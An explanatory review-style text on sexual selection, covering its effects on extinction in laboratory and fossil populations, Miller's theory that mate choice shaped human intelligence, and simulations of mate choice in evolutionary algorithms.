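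The effective size of these lines was about 400, ten times that of the beetle lines, so Pointer and colleagues' argument about small populations could explain the difference. But an earlier experiment on mites from the same stock did find that sexual selection removed harmful mutations. Bulb mites have two kinds of male: fighters, which use their thickened legs to kill rivals, and unarmed scramblers. The earlier experiment compared lines bred for fighters with lines bred for scramblers. The scrambler lines ended up with more rare variants and suffered more from inbreeding.

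Chmielewski and colleagues kept fighters and scramblers equally common in every line, to study other forms of competition separately from fighting. They suggest that either these other forms remove mutations much less effectively than lethal fights do, or adding males strengthened sexual selection less than they expected. Females paired with males from the lines with more males had a 24 per cent lower risk of dying, although theory predicts that these males would harm their mates more.

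### Fighters in a heatwave

Fights kill males, so they might endanger a population already under stress. In *Fighting Through the Heat*, Porwal, Parrett and colleagues (2025) tested this with a related mite. They exposed some populations to scent from crowded colonies, which makes fewer males develop into fighters, and this lowered the share of fighters from about 64 to 40 per cent of males. Each population started every generation with about 50 larvae. Thirty of the 42 populations also went through a 45-hour heatwave in each of eight generations, and the temperature rose from 34 to 38 degrees over the experiment.

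At first, fewer mites survived in the populations with more fighters, mainly because more males died. Heat killed more females than males, but it did not increase the extra deaths from fighting. Survival declined over the generations in all populations, probably because of inbreeding. It declined faster where fighters were rarer, so those populations had largely lost their early advantage by the end. Porwal and colleagues think fighting had removed harmful mutations from the populations with more fighters, although they did not sequence the mites.

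Three of the 15 heated populations with fewer fighters died out, and none of the 15 with more fighters did. This is only weak evidence that having more fighters protects a population, because all three extinctions would fall in the group with fewer fighters by chance about one time in nine. Two of the three populations died out because no females were left among the young adults.

In the bulb mite, by contrast, an experiment that Porwal and colleagues cite found that lines consisting almost entirely of fighters were more likely to die out when the temperature rose gradually. Bulb mites inherit the tendency to become fighters, whereas in the other species it depends mostly on crowding. Genes that promote fighting but harm females could therefore accumulate in the bulb mite lines but not in the heatwave experiment.

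Leigh and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, which pooled experiments and found that population fitness often increases when sexual selection on males is strong. This supports the beetle results, but an average over many species and measures of fitness does not show which populations benefit.

### Ten times the extinction rate in fossils

The fossil record suggests that strong sexual selection makes extinction more likely. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells. In one large group of them, males have longer shells than females to make room for their sex organs, including a large sperm pump. Palaeontologists can therefore tell the sexes apart in fossils and estimate how much males invested in reproduction.

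Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) studied 93 ostracod species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago (*High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*). A species can be missing from a layer of rock because it had died out or because no fossil of it was preserved there. To allow for this, they used a method from ecology for estimating the survival of marked animals that are not seen on every visit.

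The species whose males invested most had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those whose males invested least. These rates correspond to expected lifetimes of 1.6 and 15.5 million years. Nearly all the well-supported statistical models included an effect of sex differences on extinction, after allowing for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to. Fossils from central Alabama gave similar results.

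The difference between the sexes in these shells probably reflects competition between sperm, because there is no sign that males of living relatives use their shells to attract females or fight rivals. Martins and colleagues suggest that males used resources for sperm that could have helped them survive, or that females used resources to defend themselves against harm from males. The second explanation fits Kokko and Brooks's argument better, because male deaths alone should seldom endanger a species. But the fossil evidence is not enough to determine which explanation is right, or to rule out some other difference between the species.

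Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, found that ostracod species with very high and very low male investment both became rarer after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The shift away from high investment came largely from evolution within the surviving genera, not simply from the loss of the species with the highest investment.

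### Living birds and mammals

Studies of living species do not show a consistent pattern. In *Sexual selection and the risk of extinction in birds*, Morrow and Pitcher compared 1,030 species and found no link between extinction risk and either mating system or differences in plumage between the sexes. Martins and colleagues also list Morrow and Fricke's *Sexual selection and the risk of extinction in mammals* among the studies that found no effect.

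Narrower comparisons sometimes suggest that species under stronger sexual selection face a higher risk of extinction. One study found this pattern in swallows (*Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk*), and another linked large horns to greater risk in antelopes, cattle and their relatives. Kokko and Brooks cite evidence that birds whose sexes differ in colour were less likely to establish populations when people introduced them to Oahu and Tahiti. But Porwal and colleagues cite two studies of populations disturbed by people in which more elaborate male traits were associated with a lower risk.

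Most of these studies use substitutes for extinction, such as official threat ratings or falling populations, which largely reflect hunting and habitat loss. For example, a species may have a high threat rating because people hunt it for its horns, even if the horns would not have endangered it otherwise. The ostracod study avoids this problem because the species it covers died out long before there were people.

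### New species as well as lost ones

Sexual selection could also increase the number of species by helping populations split. If isolated populations drift towards different ornaments and preferences, as in Lande's model, they may no longer mate with each other when they meet again.

Fromonteil, Rêgo and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of sexual selection on functional and molecular reproductive divergence*, observed an early stage of reproductive divergence in seed beetles. They compared four lines that had evolved under strong sexual selection for more than 190 generations with four that had evolved under weak sexual selection. When females mated with two males, the second male's share of the young depended more on the particular combination of male and female lines among the strong-selection lines than among the weak-selection lines. The strong-selection lines had also diverged more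 in the activity of genes for reproductive proteins.

The lines had not become separate species, and earlier tests found no barrier to mating between them. The regimes differed in breeding age as well as sexual selection. Females in the strong regime could lay eggs only from the tenth day of adult life, whereas beetles in the weak regime bred only in the first two days.

Across animals, groups with stronger sexual selection tend to have more species. *Sexual selection and speciation* (Janicke, Mendelson and colleagues, 2025) combined 145 estimates from 50 studies and found an average correlation of 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.37. Sexual selection therefore explains only about 4 per cent of the variation in species numbers or rates of species formation. The correlation fell to 0.15 among studies that allowed for shared ancestry, and results varied widely between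 groups. Birds supplied 41 per cent of the estimates and insects only 6 per cent.

A correlation with species numbers does not show that sexual selection makes species split more often. Suppose one group gains 0.7 new species per existing species every million years and loses 0.6, while another gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. Both grow at the same net rate, but species in the first group die out six times as fast. Janicke and colleagues acknowledge that family trees of living species cannot reliably separate the formation of new species from the survival of old ones. Fossils can, at least in principle. In fossil ostracods, Martins and colleagues found little sign that species with high male investment formed new species faster.

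### Population size, environment and time

Population size could explain some of the disagreement, but theoretical and experimental results seem to differ on its effect. Martínez-Ruiz and Knell (2017), in *Sexual selection can both increase and decrease extinction probability*, simulated populations in changing environments. In many cases, sexual selection made small populations more likely to die out and large ones less likely. A small population can easily lose too many animals by chance, whereas a large one has time to benefit from faster adaptation. Yet the clearest experimental benefit appeared in flour beetle lines with an effective population size of only 40.

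The design of the beetle experiment probably explains the contradiction. Lumley and colleagues chose the number of breeding males and females in every generation and gave them plenty of food, so deaths among males could not shrink the lines. They also let the beetles breed in single pairs for two generations before measuring fitness, to exclude lingering harm from sexual conflict. The experiment therefore measured the genetic benefit of past sexual selection without most of the harm to population size that would accompany it in the wild.

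The environment also affects the costs. Porwal and colleagues note that experiments find benefits particularly where males have little opportunity to harass females. A benefit found in a simple laboratory container may therefore disappear where males can easily corner females, or grow where females can hide. Martínez-Ruiz and Knell add that the outcome depends on how the environment changes, how many offspring females have, and how closely males' traits depend on condition.

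The effect of strong sexual selection on extinction depends on the timescale, because the harms and benefits appear at different speeds. In the heatwave experiment, fights killed males from the start, whereas the apparent benefit took several generations to emerge. Over millions of years, the balance could change again if species whose males devote a lot of resources to mating occasionally meet a disaster they cannot survive. A ten-year laboratory experiment would almost certainly miss such a disaster. This could explain why the beetle and ostracod results differ, but the fossils do not show what killed the ostracod species.

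Pointer and colleagues recommend letting sexual selection act in threatened populations, but they warn that unequal mating success can make small populations more vulnerable to chance. A zoo that lets females choose among its males may reduce harmful mutations but also increase inbreeding.

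## Whether mate choice produced human intelligence and creativity

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses more than 25 per cent of the body's energy. It tripled in size in about two million years, and no other living primate has one like it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that mate choice explains much of this. *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, his summary of a book he published in 2000, argues that art, music, humour and much of language evolved because they attracted mates. Darwin had already suggested that language and music began as courtship.

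### Why Miller gave up the runaway

In his 1993 doctoral thesis, Miller proposed that the human brain grew through runaway sexual selection. If ancestral women happened to prefer creative, intelligent men, those men would have had more children, who would have inherited both the abilities and the taste for them. He said in Times Higher Education's *Survival of the sexiest* that many people outside academia use their wit and creativity mainly for courtship. Miller and Todd (1993) also used computers to simulate the evolution of mate preferences.

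A runaway could explain why the brain grew so fast and why human creativity is so rare among animals. But Miller came to think it predicted the wrong sex differences. If only women had chosen mates, men should be much more intelligent than women, just as peacocks have longer trains than peahens. Men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger after adjusting for body size, and the sexes do not seem to differ in general intelligence, the common factor behind scores on different mental tests. Men account for a large share of public art, music and science, but Miller accepts that this may reflect patriarchal traditions.

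The lack of sex differences is weaker evidence against a runaway than Miller thought. In Lande and Arnold's model, a runaway first changes both sexes in the same direction, and females evolve back only slowly to what is best for their own survival. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations, which may well be long enough for females to evolve back. But if a large brain was also useful to women, natural selection would not have shrunk it again.

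The philosopher Haufe (2007), in *Sexual selection and mate choice in evolutionary psychology*, criticises another of Miller's arguments. Miller had written in the book that a runaway could not explain the brain's steady growth, because runaways have no built-in bias towards larger ornaments. Haufe replies that a runaway can still make ornaments larger even if it can also make them smaller, and that Fisher proposed the process partly to explain steady increases. He also rejects Miller's earlier argument that large differences in ornaments between closely related species support the runaway. Other models of sexual selection, including Grafen's, can also explain these differences.

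### Advertising good genes

In the later version of Miller's theory, both sexes choose, and mental displays are honest signals of genetic quality. Miller estimates that about half of all human genes affect the growth of the brain, so harmful mutations in many different genes could impair it. This is the same idea as genic capture. Someone who improvises a funny story would show a potential partner that few such mutations have damaged their brain. Miller thinks that intelligence reveals genetic quality directly, whereas art, music and humour are handicaps that stay honest because they are costly. He concedes that his book did not make this distinction very clear.

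Miller also had to explain how displays could evolve among couples who stay together, since no man then has more partners than another. He proposes a process he calls fitness matching. If men and women range in quality from 1 to 4 and everybody wants the best partner available, the 4s pair up with each other, then the 3s, and so on. A 3 whose wit wins over a 4 will have children with an average quality of 3.5 instead of 3. Wit is therefore an advantage even under strict monogamy, for women as much as for men.

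Matching also doubles the variance in average quality between families, compared with random pairing. If the weakest children are the most likely to die, their deaths then remove more of the harmful mutations from the population. However, Miller acknowledged that biologists still lacked good models of sexual selection when both sexes choose, and he called better models a high priority.

The table compares the two versions. The entries for the second also draw on Miller (2007), in *Mating intelligence*.

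| | Runaway (1993) | Advertising good genes (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex differences | Large, in men's favour | Small in ability, though men may display more in public |
| Heritability | Some, in both the ability and the preference for it | Moderate to high, with large differences between people |
| Links to health | None needed | Positive, including with long life and fertility |
| Preferences | Women prefer creative, intelligent men | Both sexes find the displays attractive, especially in long-term partners |

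Several of these predictions would also be true if intelligence had evolved because it was useful. Useful traits can remain heritable, as Houle's survey of life-history traits showed. Illness and poor nutrition can damage any complex organ, so a link between intelligence and health would not be surprising. People might also want intelligent partners because such partners earn more or make better parents. The tests below are therefore better evidence on whether Miller's theory could be true than on whether it is better than its rivals.

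### Whether intelligence attracts people

People say they want intelligent and creative partners. Varella, Štěrbová and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities*, cite a survey of 37 cultures in which "artistic" and "creative" ranked sixth and seventh among the traits people wanted in a partner. But stated preferences do not closely match whom people like when they meet. A better test is to measure people's intelligence and have others rate how attractive they are.

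In *Intelligence and mate choice* (2009), Mark Prokosch and his colleagues filmed 15 men performing verbal and physical tasks, and 204 women rated the men's appeal as short-term and long-term partners. Intelligence and creativity both predicted the men's appeal as either kind of partner. According to PsyPost, however, the men's looks and the women's ratings of the men's creativity had more influence than measured intelligence did. The creativity ratings also depended partly on looks.

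Having many women rate the men makes each man's score more precise, but the study still compares only 15 men. In a sample that small, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and one unusually bright and handsome man could change the result.

Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive in videos*, repeated the test with 88 men, who took eight intelligence tests. The researchers photographed the men and filmed them reading out vowels, reading difficult newspaper headlines, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Separate groups of women, 179 in total, judged the men's looks, their intelligence and funniness, and their appeal as partners, so that a woman's opinion of a man's looks would not influence her rating of his intelligence.

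The women could tell to some extent which men were intelligent, as their average ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.34. Men who seemed intelligent were more appealing, but men who actually were more intelligent were slightly less appealing (effect −0.07, 95 per cent interval −0.11 to −0.03). Looks affected appeal far more than anything else.

Some of the women saw photographs first and then one video after another, rating the men's appeal at each step. If intelligence attracted the women, intelligent men should have gained the most appeal when the women heard them read the headlines, but they did not (0.01, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04). Funny men were more appealing, but they scored no higher on the intelligence tests and, if anything, a little lower.

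In a second study, 763 psychology students in Australia each went on about three three-minute speed dates and later took a 20-word vocabulary test. Partners could barely tell who would score well, and the correlation between scores and average ratings of intelligence was 0.12. Vocabulary had no detectable effect on appeal for men or for women (estimate −0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

The speed dates are weaker evidence against Miller's theory than this suggests. Each unit of vocabulary score raised a partner's rating of intelligence by 0.08, and each unit of that rating went with 0.30 more appeal. If people valued intelligence only as far as they noticed it, the expected effect on appeal would be about 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024, which lies inside the interval. The video study is stronger evidence against the theory, because the women in it detected intelligence better and still did not prefer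 it.

To explain why seeming intelligent helps when being intelligent does not, Driebe and colleagues suggest that good-looking people get credit for other virtues too. People may also judge intelligence by the wrong signs. In an earlier study that the paper cites, fluent speakers seemed more intelligent than others but did not score higher on tests. Driebe and colleagues argue that if intelligence had evolved as a sign of genetic quality, people should have evolved to like its reliable signs.

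Miller's account of courtship suggests that three-minute dates may be too short to reveal intelligence. If a couple talks for two hours a day at three words a second, each partner will have spoken about a million words after three months, roughly the time it might take to conceive. Miller thinks few dull people could hide their dullness for that long. A three-minute date allows only about 270 words each. The video study has the same limitation, although it also asked about long-term partners. Women's ratings of the men as long-term and short-term partners correlated at 0.92, perhaps because the short clips gave them little information for judging the two separately. A fairer test would measure people's intelligence and follow their relationships for months.

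*Is smart sexy?* reports two online experiments with 743 people that varied a potential partner's intelligence relative to the participant's. Both sexes found less intelligent partners less desirable than equals, but did not find more intelligent partners more desirable. This preference could still favour intelligence, because more people would reject someone of low intelligence. But fitness matching assumes that everybody wants the best partner, which does not fit this finding.

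Studies of how many partners people have had are no clearer. Driebe and colleagues cite one, co-authored by Miller, in which verbal intelligence correlated with a measure of mating success at 0.23 in women but only 0.05 in men. In the UK Biobank, a very large health study, genes associated with higher intelligence were linked to fewer sexual partners in men (genetic correlation −0.18).

### Artists, poets and musicians

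The evidence on creative people is also mixed. Varella and colleagues summarise work in which poets and visual artists of both sexes had more sexual partners than comparison groups. Successful male visual artists also had more partners than less successful ones, but there was no such difference among women. One study found that musicians had no more partners than other people. Another found that people with more musical aptitude had fewer partners, though men who had achieved more in music had more children.

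These comparisons cannot separate talent from fame, personality or opportunity. Where people use contraception, the number of partners is also a poor guide to the number of children, which is what matters for evolution. Varella and colleagues mention a study of a semi-nomadic group in Kenya who did not limit their family size. Visually creative people in this group tended to have fewer children, the opposite of what Miller's theory predicts. One society cannot settle the question, but this result is more direct evidence about reproduction than counts of partners are.

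Varella and colleagues asked 852 heterosexual Brazilians and Czechs to rate their talent at 16 arts and two kinds of sport. The researchers sorted these activities into five groups and compared them with 16 measures of mating and rivalry, separately for men and women. Among women, 16 of the 80 possible associations were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance. Self-rated talent is therefore probably connected to mating and rivalry in some way, but the direction varies. Women who thought themselves talented at music or the literary arts also thought they could easily find a short-term partner, yet they approved less of casual sex.

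The researchers had expected artistic talent in both sexes to correlate mainly with success at attracting partners. In men, it correlated more with rivalry towards other men, and talent at the visual arts correlated with none of the measures. Participants rated their own talent and their own prospects of finding a partner, so a confident person would score high on both without being talented or attractive.

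### Intelligence, health and sperm

If intelligence advertises good genes, intelligent people should also be healthier. Miller lists studies linking intelligence with physical health, long life, mental health and bodily symmetry. A comfortable childhood could produce several of these links by itself, through better food, schooling and medical care. Symmetry may also be a poor measure of genetic quality. Haufe cites a study of red deer in which antler symmetry showed no consistent relation to inbreeding or stress and no sign of being heritable.

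Semen quality is a more interesting case because it seems to have little to do with schooling. Khatib (2026), in *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms*, describes research by Rosalind Arden and colleagues in which more intelligent men had more sperm, a higher concentration of sperm and sperm that swam better. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.19, so intelligence explained only about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in these measures. Each man gave a single sample, and semen quality varies a lot over time, so repeated samples would give a firmer estimate, which could be larger or smaller.

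Khatib suggests that intelligence and semen quality are linked because many genes that are active in sperm also matter in the brain, so a mutation in one of them could impair both. Khatib also proposes that sexual selection made the brain and the reproductive organs evolve together. But shared genes would make intelligence and semen quality correlate even if nobody had ever chosen a partner for intelligence. The correlation supports one step of Miller's argument, that intelligence can carry information about other aspects of a man's biology, but it does not show that women have ever acted on that information.

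### Birds that solve puzzles

Experiments with birds can at least test whether females ever choose clever males. Male satin bowerbirds remove red objects from their bowers, so Jason Keagy and colleagues put barriers over red objects and timed how long each male took to remove the barrier. Faster males mated more. Khatib points out that this is only a correlation, based on a few tasks. The faster males may simply have been more vigorous, or more bothered by the colour red.

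A 2019 experiment with budgerigars came closer to testing cause and effect. Jiani Chen and colleagues let each female choose between two males, then trained the one she liked less to open puzzle boxes containing food. After watching him succeed while her favourite failed, she spent more time near the trained male. Females did not change their preference when the less preferred male had food in front of him but no puzzle to solve.

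Watching a male solve a problem can therefore change how a female treats him. But she might stay near a male that can open boxes because she hopes to eat, and staying near him does not mean she would mate with him. The experimenters had also trained the skilled males, so these males were not necessarily cleverer than their rivals and would not necessarily have fathered cleverer young. For mate choice to increase intelligence over generations, the skills that females notice must reflect inherited differences.

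Khatib also cites a study of Australian magpies in which females that did better on cognitive tests raised more young each year. This links intelligence to success in rearing young rather than in attracting a mate, which fits the simpler idea that intelligence is useful.

### A review in favour of sexual selection

Novaes and Natividade (2023), in *The sexual selection of creativity*, reviewed evidence from many fields and concluded that creativity has the characteristics of a sexually selected trait. They think mate choice shaped ornamental creativity, such as art and music, while survival shaped technical creativity, such as making tools. They do not claim that mate choice was the only cause, and they accept that showing creative people are attractive would not be enough to establish sexual selection.

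Some of their evidence hardly tests whether mate choice produced creativity. They cite many studies showing that creativity is partly heritable, with estimates from 9 per cent for musical achievement in women to 83 per cent for creative writing. But almost every mental trait that geneticists have studied is partly heritable, including many that nobody attributes to mate choice. Some of the evidence on hormones is also indirect, such as the use of artists' relative finger lengths as a substitute for measuring testosterone.

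The evidence on sex differences in creativity is mixed. In one review, women did better in 45 per cent of the studies, men did better in 23 per cent, and in the rest the result depended on the measure used. Meta-analyses have found that men do better in creative performance and in producing humour, but another review found no overall difference in creative ability. Data from China support the idea that men vary more than women in creativity, but not all samples from elsewhere do.

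Even clear sex differences would be hard to interpret. Novaes and Natividade count them as support for sexual selection, whereas Miller abandoned the runaway explanation because the sex differences in intelligence were too small, then built a theory that predicts the sexes to be similar. If either result supports some version of sexual selection, comparing the sexes can help choose between versions but cannot show that mate choice was involved.

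The review's evidence is thinner on mating, the topic most relevant here. Novaes and Natividade find that creative people, especially in the arts, seem more attractive in rich Western societies. They acknowledge that creativity was not particularly attractive in one other society, and call for more research on mating and reproduction outside rich Western societies. Creativity may therefore be attractive in some societies today, but the review's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports.

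### What present-day mating says about the past

Haufe complains more generally that studies of this kind don't show whether people with particular mate preferences had more surviving children. The psychologist David Buss asked 10,047 people in 37 cultures what they wanted in a partner, and many evolutionary psychologists have built on his results, but he had no data on surviving children. Even that data would not be enough, because the selection that matters is supposed to have happened in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and nobody can collect such data for that period.

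Miller replies that people have probably inherited their ancestors' preferences, so researchers can study those preferences today, separately from the displays they supposedly favoured. He also argues that his theory does not depend on exactly how people mated in prehistory, because only perfectly random mating would have made mate choice irrelevant, but he concedes that his reconstruction of prehistoric mating is provisional.

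The second reply shows only that mate choice had some effect, which hardly anyone would deny. A slight preference for witty partners would be non-random mating but might have added very little to brain size. The first reply makes the theory testable. If today's preferences can support the theory, Driebe and colleagues' results must count against it. Anyone who dismisses those results because modern students are unlike Pleistocene foragers must also disregard the surveys in which people say they want intelligent partners.

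Haufe also objects to Miller's view that whatever animals find attractive probably indicates fitness. Miller suspected that selection would quickly eliminate any bias towards less fit mates. Haufe answers that, in Kirkpatrick's model, a preference for males that survive less well can spread and persist. That is true when being choosy does not reduce the chooser's own reproductive success, but Pomiankowski and Bulmer showed that even a small reduction undermines such a preference unless something else maintains it. Months of human courtship almost certainly cause some reduction, so Miller's suspicion is more reasonable than Haufe allows, though it does not show what any particular human preference indicates.

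### Useful abilities and ornamental ones

The most obvious objection to Miller's theory is that intelligence is useful, and he agrees that it is. He writes that it predicts performance and learning in every important area of life, and he excludes perception, foraging, parenting and much else from his theory. He also admits that he may have neglected how language and creativity help people teach children, make friends, trade and fight other tribes. He says he meant to stress a benefit that others had overlooked.

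Miller argues that survival value alone cannot explain large brains and language, because then other species should have evolved them too. But the same objection applies to his own theory, since many species choose their mates by display and no others have evolved language. He answers that sexual selection is unpredictable and rarely happens the same way twice. That would allow a unique outcome, but it would also allow almost any other. Large brains may also be rare because they use so much energy that they are worth having only in unusual circumstances.

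A purely ornamental mental ability would help its owner to win mates and do nothing else. It would not help with finding food, raising children or getting on with other people, even indirectly, through practice that improved other skills. Convincing examples are hard to find, even among the abilities that Miller discusses.

A large vocabulary may impress a partner without having evolved for that purpose. Miller says that the average person knows about 60,000 words, whereas Basic English, a simplified language from the 1920s, has only 850, and people have written astronomy textbooks in it. He concludes that most words have little practical use and must serve to advertise the speaker's intelligence. But someone limited to 850 words has to use long phrases where another person could use one precise term. People can also pick up rare words by listening and reading, using an ability to learn that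 is valuable for other reasons.

Humour looks more like an ornament. In the video study, funny men were more attractive but no more intelligent, so women who chose them were not choosing intelligence. This counts against Miller's claim that humour advertises intelligence, but it would fit an arbitrary ornament. Yet a sense of humour probably also helps people make friends and defuse quarrels, and a funny partner is good company for years.

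The stone handaxe shows how one product can be both useful and ornamental. Novaes and Natividade give it as an example of a tool, while Miller treats it as a sexually selected display that lasted for over 1.5 million years. Its sharp edge is useful for cutting, but if the maker spent extra hours making the axe symmetrical and this did not help it cut, mate choice is one possible explanation for the extra work. So it makes more sense to ask how much of an ability goes beyond its practical use than to call the whole ability useful or ornamental.

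Miller suggests that mate choice may reward an imaginative fantasy over a dull truth. Natural selection, by contrast, should favour a mind that represents the world accurately, since mistakes about predators or food can be fatal. His example is the Mormon leader Brigham Young, whose visions, in Miller's view, revealed imagination and intelligence and attracted 27 wives, whether or not the visions were true. If he is right, people could become better at inventing stories without understanding the world better.

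He also compares sexual selection to venture capital, because it can support a costly new trait long before the trait has any practical benefit. This might explain why the brain began to grow long before clear signs of technological progress appeared. But a larger brain may have helped people teach, gossip and form alliances, which leave no fossils, even while they were making the same stone tools as their ancestors.

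## Mate choice in computer simulations and evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms are programs that imitate natural selection. Biologists use them to study evolution, and engineers use them to search for good designs. Programmers decide whether the individuals in an artificial population choose their mates and what they can base the choice on. They can therefore run the same population with and without mate choice to see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with the evolution of the human brain.

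### From a fixed score to a choice of partner

Suppose an engineer wants a formula that fits a set of measurements. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random formulas and scores each one by how well it fits, a score called its fitness. To pick a parent, the program might hold a tournament, drawing five formulas at random and taking the best. It picks a second parent the same way, swaps parts of the two (crossover) and makes a few random changes (mutation). Formulas made this way form the next generation, and the program repeats the cycle many times.

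In *Mate Choice in Evolutionary Computation*, Leitão and Machado change only how the program picks the second parent. The first parent still has to win a tournament, but it then compares several random candidates by its own preferences and mates with the most attractive one. Offspring inherit preferences as well as formulas, so both can evolve. An individual can now leave offspring because it scores well or because others find it attractive.

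Many other algorithms with mate choice use a fixed rule, such as choosing the candidate most similar to the first parent or most different from it. Such a rule cannot produce a Fisher process because the preference never changes.

### Populations that wander

In the simplest simulation in Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, there was no score at all. Each of 100 individuals had two traits, such as the size of its antennae and the greenness of its wings, and no fixed sex. The program produced each new generation as follows:

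1. Pick one individual at random as the mother and another as a possible father.
2. Calculate the chance that she accepts him. Her ideal mate differs from one of her own parents by an amount and in a direction that her genes determine. She might, for example, want a mate with greener wings than that parent had. The chance is highest if he matches her ideal, and falls steadily to zero the more he differs from it.
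3. Calculate the chance that he accepts her. His ideal is simply one of his own parents.
4. Multiply the two chances. If she would accept him 60 per cent of the time and he would accept her 50 per cent of the time, they mate with a probability of 30 per cent.
5. If they do not mate, try another father. After 500 failures, give up on this mother and pick a new one.
6. If they mate, create two offspring by crossover, and mutate each bit of their genes with a probability of 1 per cent.
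7. Stop after 50 matings, when the next generation has 100 members.

At the start, all the mothers preferred higher values of both traits, and the population evolved in that direction for about 50 generations. By about generation 200, chance mutations had begun to shift the preferences in a different direction, and the population followed. It never settled. The traits evolved to match the preferences, which were themselves evolving to match the available mates.

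Miller and Todd then added natural selection by making individuals with low values of both traits more likely to become parents. In one run, the preferences at first pointed the opposite way. The population followed them for about a dozen generations before natural selection reversed its course, and it took about 200 generations to reach the best combination for survival. When preferences and natural selection initially agreed, the population got there within 50. In both runs it stayed for many generations and then left because the preferences had drifted. Todd and Miller's *Biodiversity through sexual selection* describes a similar run of 3,000 generations, in which the population spent long periods away from the traits best for survival.

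The design of the program encouraged this wandering. Miller and Todd set a minimum difference between a mother's ideal and her parent, so preferences could change direction but could not disappear. With only 100 individuals, chance also changed preferences much faster than it would in a large population. A mother could reject 499 partners and, if she accepted the 500th, have as many young as one who accepted the first. In Pomiankowski and Bulmer's models, by contrast, such preferences disappear if choosing reduces fitness even slightly. The simulation shows that directional preferences can draw a population away from what is best for survival, but not that they would last if searching reduced fitness.

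### New species from preference alone

Mate preferences can also split a population. In *Parental Guidance Suggested*, Todd and Miller (1993) describe a model they first published in 1991, in which individuals prefer mates with traits close to a particular ideal. All individuals survive equally well, and no geographic barrier separates them. Mutation and crossover occasionally produce a few individuals that differ from the rest but accept one another as mates. If they breed, they form a second cluster that seldom mates with the first, and the two clusters then drift apart by chance. Todd and Miller called this the Quicksilver model because shaken mercury breaks into drops in a similar way.

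The result depends on how the program looks for partners. Suppose 10 of the 100 individuals belong to a new cluster and everyone mates only within their own cluster. Because the program keeps trying new fathers for the same mother, about 10 per cent of successful mothers come from the small cluster, so it keeps its share of the population. If the program instead picked a new mother and a new father after every refusal, 81 per cent of the pairs it tried would come from within the large cluster and only 1 per cent from within the small one. The small cluster would then get about one mating in 82 and would probably vanish within a generation or two. Todd and Miller chose their procedure partly to avoid this. It lets members of a rare type search almost without limit, whereas a rare animal in nature might die before it found a mate.

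Two other simplifications made species less likely to last. The population could not exceed 100, so new species competed with old ones for places. With only two traits, separate clusters often drifted back together.

When Todd and Miller combined splitting with directional preferences, new species rarely formed at first, because the whole population evolved in the same direction. Species formed and diverged only after they adjusted the program so that mutation changed traits and preferences more slowly. They also kept the shift in mothers' ideals small and made individuals very choosy. Preferences can therefore both split a population and drive the parts in different directions, but only under some settings.

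Todd and Miller think this helps explain why there are so many species of animals and flowering plants, which made up about 1.36 million of the roughly 1.5 million species that biologists had described at the time. Animals choose their mates, and pollinators choose which flowers to visit. But animals and flowering plants differ from fungi and bacteria in many other ways, and, as Todd and Miller acknowledge, large organisms are easier to find. Among animals, Janicke and colleagues found only a weak link between sexual selection and species diversity.

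### Learning whom to prefer

Some young birds learn from their parents what a mate should look like, which biologists call sexual imprinting. Lesser snow geese can be blue or white, and seem to prefer mates of their parents' colour. Todd and Miller asked whether this kind of learning could evolve if it gave no survival advantage. They added a gene with two versions. One made an individual choose mates by its inherited preference, and the other made it choose them by the appearance of one of its parents.

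No individual in the starting population learned its preference. In 20 runs, the gene version for learning took an average of 126 generations to spread to everyone. In 20 other runs the gene had no effect, so this version could spread only by chance, and it took an average of 523 generations. Some of these runs had not finished by generation 999 and were counted as 999, so the true average without selection may be longer.

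Learning helped because the population's traits kept changing. An inherited preference could be out of date, whereas a parent's appearance showed what had attracted a mate one generation earlier. Individuals needed an average of 2.44 mating attempts to find a partner in populations where everyone learned, compared with 3.57 where everyone inherited their preferences. Learning spread fastest at moderate mutation rates. Inherited preferences worked almost as well when there was little mutation, and a parent's appearance was a poor guide to the available mates when more than about 6 per cent of bits mutated in each generation.

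Populations of learners also split into new species about three times as often, according to a preliminary analysis. But when Todd and Miller added natural selection for a slowly changing combination of traits, populations of learners kept up with it less well than populations with inherited preferences, because learners preferred mates that resembled the previous generation, whose traits were already out of date. Sexual selection had favoured the ability to learn because it helped individuals find mates, even though it hindered adaptation to the environment.

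### Songs and swimmers

In 1997, Gregory Werner and Peter Todd simulated males that sang and females that judged them, and let both songs and tastes evolve. The songs were most varied and changed fastest when females inherited their tastes but also liked to be surprised. To surprise a female, a male had to lead her to expect a particular note and then sing a different one. The songs served only to attract females, so they could not interfere with a useful ability.

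Ventrella's simulated creatures could face such a conflict because they had to swim to food as well as attract mates. In *Sexual Swimmers*, Ventrella (1996) showed that swimming could evolve without a fitness score, since good swimmers ate more and reached more mates. In *Attractiveness vs. Efficiency*, Ventrella (1998) asked whether mate preferences would make the creatures swim less efficiently.

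Each simulation began with 1,000 "swimbots" and 2,000 pieces of food in a square pool. Swimbots that ran low on energy looked for food instead of mates, so wasteful swimmers had less time to breed. In the first experiments, each swimbot inherited a favourite colour and looked for mates with that colour on any part of the body. Large parts that moved a lot were especially attractive.

Ventrella hoped that these preferences would hinder swimming. Some body parts became larger and moved more, but swimming efficiency rose as fast as it did without mate preferences. Ventrella had built in the attraction to size and movement, and it happened to favour features that go with good swimming, since many efficient ways of swimming involve large, vigorous movements. He suggested that the preferences had evolved to favour features of swimbots that already swam well, but only the favourite colour could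 evolve.

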